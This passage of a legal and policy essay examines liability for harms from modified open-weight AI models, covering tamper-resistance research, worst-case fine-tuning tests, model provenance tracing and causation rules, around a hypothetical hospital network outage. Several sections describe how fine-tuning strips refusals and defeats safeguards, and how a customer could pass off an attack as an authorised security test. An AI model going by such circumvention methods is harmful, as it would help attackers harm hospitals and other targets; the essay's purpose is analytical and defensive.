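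The trend is encouraging, but the absolute amounts of training are tiny. By the same formula, training a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens would take one chip about half a minute. The result can't be compared directly with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested models with expert questions about biological threats instead of measuring how well they predict text.

Two other studies also found that filtering affects larger models more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of biological models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not other proteins. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. It warns that this trend could reverse,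 because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from examples in a user's prompt.

The evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones that matter most. The largest filtered model in these experiments had about 7 billion weights. Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has about a trillion, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

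| Experiment | Model size (weights) | Tampering | Outcome | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues) | 8 billion | Up to 26 attacks, usually of 500 steps | Held on average; Qi and colleagues later broke it | About 11 points of accuracy on unrelated subjects |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | Substantial resistance | Under 1 percent of training compute |
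| Filtering with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | Medical text until the model caught up | Caught up after 2.09 million tokens | Slight loss of general ability, more in biology |
| Seven published defences (Hossain and colleagues) | About 8 billion | Nine kinds of attack | None held | From little to most of the model's score on a general test |

### Hosting and staged release

A developer that hosts its model can screen customers' training examples, add examples of safe behaviour, and test or repair the altered model before the customer uses it. Hossain and colleagues note that these measures need central control over fine-tuning, so they suit commercial hosts and are mostly unavailable for published weights.

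Hosting doesn't solve the problem completely. Researchers have designed training data that passes a host's screening and still makes the model harmful.

Hosting also works well with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a separate database that only trusted customers' models can access. A vaccine laboratory would then get a more useful model than an anonymous customer would. If the developer published both the weights and the database, anyone could combine them.

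In a staged release, a developer starts with a hosted model and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders as possible stages. The company argues that a model too risky to publish today may become safe enough once defenders have had time to repair their systems. Staging can reduce the harm that altered copies do, but it doesn't make the weights harder to alter.

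### Testing the worst case

A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what malicious users could do with it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and improve its performance in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million.

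The altered model refused almost no requests, and its other abilities were undamaged. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. Hacking scores barely changed. On simulated networks, which are closer to real attacks than puzzles are, neither version succeeded without hints. Overall, the altered model remained below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group also judged the altered versions to be below "High."

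This test was much more informative than checking whether the released model refuses bad requests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They used fairly simple scaffolding and had little training data for some skills. They compared the altered model with other open-weight models that had not been altered in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those other models could do. They also warn that small risks from successive releases could add up.

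The reassuring result on hacking quickly became outdated. Thinking Machines Lab recounts that by April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that one of its models had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. A similar test of an open-weight model with those abilities would probably be much less reassuring.

Thinking Machines Lab ran a worst-case fine-tuning study on Inkling and had four outside organisations test the model. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Because this finding concerns only added risk, it would not protect the company under a liability rule that made publishers pay for all the harm their models do.

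### Scaffolding around an unchanged model

Researchers working on tamper resistance mostly try to protect a model's refusals or keep specific knowledge out of it. Neither approach would necessarily have prevented the hospital outage. Even with a perfect defence against fine-tuning, the firm could still have built its scaffolding around the unaltered model. The model would presumably refuse an open request to attack a hospital, but the customer could describe the job as an authorised security test, which is what the product is for.

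Scaffolding can also put back knowledge that a developer has removed. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. An additional safeguard helped prevent this, but no combination they tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. They argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is good for facts that people can look up but weaker for hacking, where much of the danger is that the model does hours of skilled work by itself.

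Hacking is also hard to filter because it relies heavily on ordinary programming, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for most customers. The filtering experiments above all concerned biology or medicine, where much of the danger lies in specialised facts. When the altered gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was usually because of general faults such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon. A developer that fixes those faults to improve its model as an assistant will probably also make it more capable of hacking.

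Better scaffolding might fix some of the same faults after release. Wallace and colleagues gained no more than four percentage points from the extra methods they tried on hacking puzzles, but they note that others have done better with systems that divide the work among several agents. Casper and colleagues say that undiscovered abilities in open-weight models are poorly understood.

The effect of liability therefore depends on the danger. For biological weapons, it could plausibly lead to careful filtering, which is inexpensive and seems to help. For hacking, there is no good evidence that the company could achieve the 40 percent reduction assumed in the running case after publishing the weights, so liability would mostly affect whether and when it published them.

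### Which rule rewards research?

Better safeguards may still be possible, and liability could encourage developers to look for them. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that developers may be negligent if criminals can easily adapt their models to cause serious harm. But if nobody knows how to make a released model resist such changes, a court could fault the developer only for releasing the weights.

Negligence gives developers little reason to invent new safeguards. Suppose a $2 million research project has an even chance of discovering the company's 40 percent precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the company $4 million a year in expected damages and cost $1.5 million a year. The project would be worth $1.25 million a year on average and pay for itself in less than two years. Under negligence, the company owes nothing for lacking a safeguard that doesn't exist. If the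 research succeeds, the company has to spend $1.5 million a year on the precaution or risk being found careless, so it would be better off not doing the research.

Strict liability also has a weakness here, because the company can stop publishing the model's weights. If it publishes with the precaution, it bears the $1.5 million annual cost and still faces $6 million a year in expected damages. Unless publishing is worth at least $7.5 million a year to the company, it will keep the weights private and have no use for the research. For a developer that gives its model away, publishing may well be worth less than that.

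Other developers can also copy a published safeguard, so even a strictly liable company would get only part of the benefit of its research. This may be why much of the work described above came from universities, non-profit groups and the British government's AI Security Institute. If outsiders invent most safeguards, the more important question is whether developers adopt them.

Negligence is better at encouraging developers to adopt available precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned the crews about. An American appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though few tugs carried radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt "new and available devices". By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer careless for publishing a capable model without filtering out material on biological weapons,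 even if its competitors didn't filter either.

Negligence is difficult to apply here because the court has to know which safeguards work. In the autumn of 2024, a developer could have pointed to TAR as the best available protection, and a judge might well have accepted it as reasonable care. A few months later, Qi and colleagues showed that repeating the same attacks could defeat it. The developer might therefore have escaped liability under negligence with a safeguard that barely worked, whereas strict liability would have given it a reason to check whether the safeguard was effective.

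Shared tests could make negligence easier to apply. If an independent body rated models as testers rate safes, a court could ask whether a developer had met the rating that was standard when it published its model. TamperBench is a start, and another new benchmark, TamperTest, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. The rating body would have to state which attacks each rating covered, and courts would have to avoid treating a rating as evidence of resistance to other attacks.

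### Does liability discourage testing?

Few developers publish the results of tampering tests. Casper and colleagues found no such results in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what happens once someone removes the safeguards.

A rule that limits liability to "reasonably foreseeable" harm could discourage developers from testing their models. Suppose a company runs a worst-case test, learns that a fine-tuned version of its model can shut down a hospital network, and publishes the weights anyway. The hospital's lawyers will show the jury the test report. If the company never runs the test, it can argue that nobody could have expected the attack. The ARCH Act's five-year clause for published weights uses the words "reasonably foreseeable", so a publisher might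 benefit from not testing even under that strict liability law.

Courts can limit this advantage by asking what the developer should have known. Now that OpenAI has described its worst-case test and Hossain and colleagues have released their software, a large developer would have trouble arguing that it had no way to find out. The European Union's Product Liability Directive similarly gives manufacturers a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a developer gains nothing by refusing to run a test that others know how to run.

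The excuse that developers could not foresee modification is also becoming weaker, because they openly invite it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the company released the weights partly to support fine-tuning, and it lists agents and tool use among the intended uses. A developer that publishes such a document could hardly claim that modification surprised it, though it could still dispute whether it should have foreseen a particular harmful ability.

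Strict liability without a foreseeability test removes most of a developer's incentive to remain ignorant of its model's dangers. The company pays for the outage whether or not it knew about the danger, so it may as well test the model before deciding whether to publish it. Testing still carries some legal risk, because American courts often award punitive damages against defendants that knew of a danger and ignored it. That risk is much smaller for a developer that acts on its test results than for one that ignores them.

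It is hard to say how much fear of lawsuits explains the lack of published tests. Developers may also want to save money, avoid bad publicity or release their models sooner. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab ran worst-case tests and published accounts of them without a special liability shield, so existing law doesn't deter every developer from testing and publishing.

Legislators could prevent developers from benefiting from ignorance by requiring tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model. They would need to specify how much effort the tests must involve. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing alone. A developer that spent $1,000 on fine-tuning could truthfully report that it had tested its model, yet learn very little about what a well-funded criminal group could do with it.

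## Tracing a harm to the base model or to the modification

After the outage, the hospital would need to establish which base model the attack used, what the company and the firm had each added to the model's hacking ability, and whether those additions caused the outage. Experts can often identify the base model if they have access to the modified one. Measuring what each party added is much harder, and the usual legal test of causation produces odd results when two contributions work mainly in combination.

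### Identifying the base model

The hospital could first ask a court to order the firm to disclose which model it had downloaded. The firm would probably tell the truth, since naming a rich company would give it someone to share the damages with. If the firm had closed and left no records, an expert could test a copy of its product.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's answers. The tester gives the suspect model and a possible parent the same random snippets of text and counts how often both predict the same next token. Any two language models agree some of the time, so the tester also counts how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of unrelated control models. Suppose the firm's product agrees with the company's model on 1,500 of 3,000 snippets and with the closest control on 1,200. That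 gap is far too large to be chance, so the tester would conclude that the product derives from the company's model.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Between 90 and 95 percent of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real ones. That is good enough for a civil court, which usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. But the result depends heavily on the controls. With four controls picked at random from a varied collection of small models, fewer than 10 percent of the matches were correct, because specialised models resemble others in the same field. The company's lawyers would question the choice of controls. The researchers also assume that the modifier is not trying to disguise the model's origin.

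An expert who has the weights can compare them directly, since fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) samples weights from the same positions in two models and compares them, along with several broader statistics. It picked the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. This test is small. If the comparisons were independent, a tool that falsely matched 2.8 percent of wrong parents would still make no false matches about one time in twenty. A modifier can rearrange a model's weights without changing its behaviour, which defeats three of the tool's four kinds of comparison.

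Identifying a modified model's family is easier than identifying its exact parent. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method based on how models refuse requests, which matched all 76 modified models tested to the correct family out of six. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compared the words that models rank as most likely after 250 prompts. They tested five models that DeepSeek made by training other developers' models on the outputs of its own R1. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first for one model and second, behind a close relative, for the other four.

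The hospital may only need to identify the model family, since one company usually makes every model in it. The exact release matters if liability ends a fixed time after publication, as it may under the ARCH Act's five-year clause.

Wu and colleagues also found that such tests could implicate the wrong company. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, while fine-tuned models and their real bases averaged 0.39. The comparison included only three pairs of each kind, but an expert who relied on similar outputs alone could accuse a developer that had merely used the same public training data.

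Disputes over whether one model was built on another have already occurred. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of building a model on one of Alibaba's. The group cited a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' weights, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

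All these tests need either a copy of the modified model or a way to query it. If an unknown criminal had attacked the hospital from a private computer, the hospital would have only the traces left on its own network. Provenance tests therefore work better when there is a known modifier to sue than when the original developer is the only party the hospital could hope to collect from.

### Chains, merges and distilled models

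The firm may not have downloaded the company's model directly. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. One IBM model had 146 documented descendants over five generations. Eighteen were direct children, of which five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantizations (compressed copies). Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own.

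Information gets lost along these chains. On average, a modified model's documentation is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of modified models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated". The licence changed in 15 percent of about 320,000 parent-child links, usually to a more permissive one and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. If the company's licence had banned attacks on hospitals, someone using a model three generations later might never have seen the ban.

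Bin Adil and Aamir also cite an earlier finding that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, which hosted 2.9 million repositories by July 2026, have no recorded parent. Models with two or more rounds of modification probably account for a minority of use, however, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that they receive 7 percent of downloads.

A merged model combines the weights of two or more parent models, usually by something close to a weighted average, so an expert can sometimes work out how much each parent contributed. The creator of a model called Monarch-7B had published its proportions as 36, 34 and 30 percent, and Bin Adil and Aamir recovered all three to within about one percentage point. But they had to know which parents to look for. When they left the true parent of another model off the list of candidates, the method assigned 44 percent to one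 of that model's grandparents.

Even knowing exactly what share of the weights each parent model supplied would not settle which developer is to blame, because a parent that supplied 30 percent of the weights might have supplied nearly all of the hacking ability. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes naming a set of related models, chosen to include all the true ancestors with a stated level of confidence, instead of a single parent, and reports tests on 455 models. A set would suit joint and several liability better than an exclusive rule, which requires a single developer to pay.

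Distillation is harder to trace, because the new model does not have to contain any of the old one's weights. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to alter a model's outputs slightly so that any model trained on them picks up a statistical mark. The researchers tested how reliably the mark could be detected by comparing 100 trials using marked outputs with 100 using unmarked ones.

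The developer has to plant this mark in advance, and may want to do so to catch rivals that copy its model. But the ARCH Act could make the developer liable for harm done by those copies, and the mark would then help victims prove their case against the developer. A law that extends liability to distilled models might therefore discourage developers from making distillation traceable.

### What the modification added

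A court can know which base model was used without knowing how much of the danger came from it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results on improvements such as tools, better prompts and scaffolding, and estimated how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same gains. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

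Later experiments measured gains in hacking ability directly. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to eight hours of computing on one advanced chip, which would cost about $24 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. They tried repeated attempts, longer attempts, better prompts, a better workflow and training on the agent's own successes. Within that limit, they raised an agent's score on problems from a high-school hacking competition by more than 40 percent relative to its starting score.

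Wei and colleagues deliberately avoided outside knowledge because using it would have made it unclear whether the risk came from the model or from the added information. The firm in the running case did not avoid it, so some of its product's ability came from whoever wrote the attacks in its training data.

The evidence on scaffolding is more mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best outside scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by almost 40 percent in late 2024. The advantage has since shown signs of shrinking. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing the scaffold shifted results on a version of the same test by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

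Other comparisons found almost no effect from changing the scaffold. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models with METR's general ones. It estimated the length of task that each combination of model and scaffold could complete, and found no significant advantage for either company's scaffold.

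The largest effects came from particular combinations of model, scaffold and task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on general research tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. It changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by only about 6 points. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

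Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited how much text a model could process at once. Adding a scaffold that shortened old results and intervened when the model got stuck raised the number of software problems it solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Such a scaffold makes the most difference when the model has little space left for text.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same model in the same scaffold, a check that most earlier studies lacked. Changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome on 13 percent of 45 hard software problems, and so did rerunning the model in the same scaffold. Someone comparing single runs could therefore mistake luck for the effect of a modification. Liu and Han also found some real differences between scaffolds, but these depended on the model. The OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below its two rivals with one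 model, but 14 points above one of those rivals with another model on a different set of problems.

A scaffold therefore has no fixed contribution that an expert could look up and present in court. The expert would have to test the combination of model and scaffold that caused the harm.

A customer can also make a product more dangerous without modifying it, by letting it run for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8 percent of the hacking tasks were solved only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million per attempt. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the contributions of the scaffold and the model.

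The hospital could still commission its own experiment, in which an expert would build a copy of its network and attack it many times with different combinations of model and modification. Each combination would need about 280 attempts to distinguish reliably between a 4 percent and a 10 percent chance of success. At $10 an attempt, AISI's average with the larger budget, testing two combinations would cost $5,600, which is trivial next to a $1 billion claim. The parties would probably argue more about whether the copy was accurate, since the hospital would have repaired its real network by then.

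### Two causes of one outage

Suppose the experts ran these tests and agreed on the results. Suppose also that without the company's model, the customer would have used the next-best free model, which is no help in the attack unless someone modifies it. The table shows the chance that one attempt to shut down the hospital network succeeds.

| | Without the firm's modification | With the firm's modification |
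|---|---|---|
| Without the company's model | 1% (the same as without AI) | 4% (using the next-best free model) |
| With the company's model | 2% | 10% |

Together, the model and the modification raise the chance of harm from 1 percent to 10 percent, an increase of 9 points. Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Without the developer's model, the chance would have been 4 percent, so the developer added 6 points. Without the modification, it would have been 2 percent, so the modifier added 8. These contributions total 14 points rather than 9 because 5 points arise only when the model and the modification are combined, and the test attributes those points to both parties.

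The Shapley value avoids this. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group achieves together. Each party's share is the average amount it adds to the total when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order | Company adds | Firm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Company first | 1 point (from 1% to 2%) | 8 points (from 2% to 10%) |
| Firm first | 6 points (from 4% to 10%) | 3 points (from 1% to 4%) |
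| Average | 3.5 points | 5.5 points |

The shares now add up to 9. If a court applied them to the $1 billion loss, the company would owe $350 million and the firm $550 million. The remaining $100 million reflects the 1 percent chance that the attack would have succeeded without AI.

These shares depend on what other developers have released. If the firm had no other free model to modify, its work would be useless without the company's model. The company would add 1 point if it came first and 9 if it came second, an average of 5, and the firm's average would be 4. The company would then owe $500 million instead of $350 million for the same model and attack.

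Substitutes are common. OpenAI found that on most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. A court would also have to choose a date for the comparison, because a model with no substitute at its release might have several by the time of the attack.

The method fails when the base model has a perfect substitute. If a rival had published an equally capable model, the company's model would add nothing, whether it is counted before or after the modification, and the company's share would be zero. If the customer had used the rival's model instead, the rival could make the same argument. The court in *Kingston*, where two fires had merged, rejected a similar one.

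The answer also depends on whom the court includes. The calculation above takes the customer's attack for granted. If the court includes the customer as a third party, without whom the chance of an attack is zero, the same method assigns about $217 million to the company, $317 million to the firm and $467 million to the customer. A court might reasonably prefer that division, but the experiments would give it no reason to. Shapley values also measure only effects, so they don't distinguish between a firm that checked its customers carefully and one that checked nobody.

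A civil court would normally ask whether, more likely than not, the outage would have been avoided without the company's model, rather than divide the loss by probabilities like these. Out of every 100 attempts with both the model and the modification, 10 succeed, and 4 of those would also have succeeded with the modified substitute, assuming that a better tool never turns a success into a failure. So there is a 60 percent chance that the company's model made the difference, and by the same reasoning an 80 percent chance that the modification did. Both chances exceed 50 percent, so the hospital could prove causation against both the company and the modifier.

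But if the rival's free model were modestly better, so that the modified substitute succeeded 6 percent of the time instead of 4, the chance that the company's model made the difference would fall to 40 percent. The hospital would then fail the ordinary test against the company and might recover nothing from it, which could save the company $1 billion.

### When nobody can prove the shares

Courts have long dealt with harms that are hard to divide among defendants. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal* (1952), salt water from two companies' pipelines ran into a man's lake and killed his fish. He could not show how many fish each company had killed, but the Texas Supreme Court held that he could recover the whole loss from either of them. If the company and the firm were both legally at fault, the hospital could argue that its outage was also a single harm. If the court agreed, the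 hospital could collect the whole $1 billion from either one, without an expert having to calculate each one's share.

A different problem arises when only one defendant caused the harm and nobody knows which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof, so each hunter had to show that the pellet was not his. The same rule could help a hospital that had narrowed the source of the attack to two models whose developers had both been careless. It would be much less fair with fifty developers, since each one probably did not cause the harm. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act shifts the burden only on whether a substantial alteration caused the harm.

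Market-share liability applies to larger groups of possible defendants. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over cancers and other conditions they blamed on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later few of the women could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay according to its share of the market unless it proved it could not have made the pills in question.

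Suppose the hospital knew that a criminal had used some open-weight model but not which one. If the company accounted for 40 percent of downloads of the models capable of such an attack, it would pay $400 million.

The comparison with DES has serious weaknesses. All the companies made the drug to the same formula, so each pill was about equally dangerous. One AI model, however, may be far better at hacking than another. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to lead paint in *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), partly because the pigments differed in how harmful they were. Download figures are also a flawed measure of market share, because they include downloads by schools and researchers and miss copies that people pass on privately. A court could weight each model's share by its measured hacking ability, but it would then need the kind of evidence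 that market-share liability is meant to do without.

The rule also works best over many cases. When thousands of women sue, a company that made a tenth of the pills pays for roughly a tenth of the injuries, even if some of the women it pays took another company's pills. But there may be only one billion-dollar outage, and most of the companies paying for it would have had nothing to do with it.

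The hospital also might not recover everything. California later held that each company in a case like *Sindell* owes only its own share. If Chinese developers accounted for the other 60 percent of downloads and the hospital could not collect from them, it would lose $600 million.

### Does channeling avoid the problem?

Channeling would spare the hospital most of this argument, because the original developer would owe the whole loss whether the company added 3.5 points or 5. The hospital would still have to identify the base model and prove that it helped cause the outage. The plaintiffs at Three Mile Island lost because they could not prove causation. Identifying the source is easy under nuclear law, because a reactor has a fixed location and a licensed operator, but a modified model may come with no record of its origin.

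If the developer can sue the others for contribution, they will still have to settle each party's share. Tsalidis's bill would base contribution on "proportionate causal contribution" and lists factors for courts to consider, but it gives no formula. A judge could use but-for effects, Shapley values or a rough impression. Channeling still helps the hospital, because it can be paid before the dispute over shares begins.

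How much they argue will depend on who has money. The firm's $5 million would hardly pay for the experts. But suppose a second frontier developer had made the modification, and the two of them paid the full $1 billion. On the figures above, the company would owe 39 percent if the court took the next-best free model into account and 56 percent if it did not. The difference is $167 million, so both sides would have good reason to fight over whether the court should consider that model.

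A law can avoid this second lawsuit by making the developer's liability exclusive and allowing no recourse, though this would somewhat weaken modifiers' incentives to take care. It could instead let the developer recover the whole loss, but only from a careless modifier. The court would have to decide whether the firm should have checked its customers, but not how much of the hacking ability the firm contributed.

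Even under an exclusive rule, the legislature would have to define when a model still derives from the original developer's, and some of the difficulty of tracing harm would move to that definition. A lightly fine-tuned copy clearly does. It is less clear whether the definition should cover a merge in which the developer's model supplied 5 percent of the weights, or a model distilled partly from its outputs and partly from a competitor's. If three developers' models were merged in nearly equal parts, there would be no single original developer. The legislature could hold the largest contributor of weights liable, but that share, though easy to measure, may have little to do with the danger. It could also hold all three jointly liable and give up exclusivity.

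The definition would also have to specify how much the model must have contributed to the event. A customer might break into the hospital with an ordinary hacking program and use the model only to choose which files to lock. If the rule covered any involvement of AI, developers would pay for many attacks that would have succeeded without the model. If it required a material contribution, the company would have a reason to produce the same experiments and experts as before. The stakes would be higher, because under the rule the company would owe either the whole $1 billion or nothing.

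Legislators could make some of these disputes cheaper by requiring anyone who sells a modified model to name its base and keep a copy of every version sold. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to fingerprint a model with 7 billion weights, so checking a seller's statement would usually cost very little. The records would not help against a criminal who modifies a model privately, and they would identify a model's base without showing how much of the model's ability came from it.
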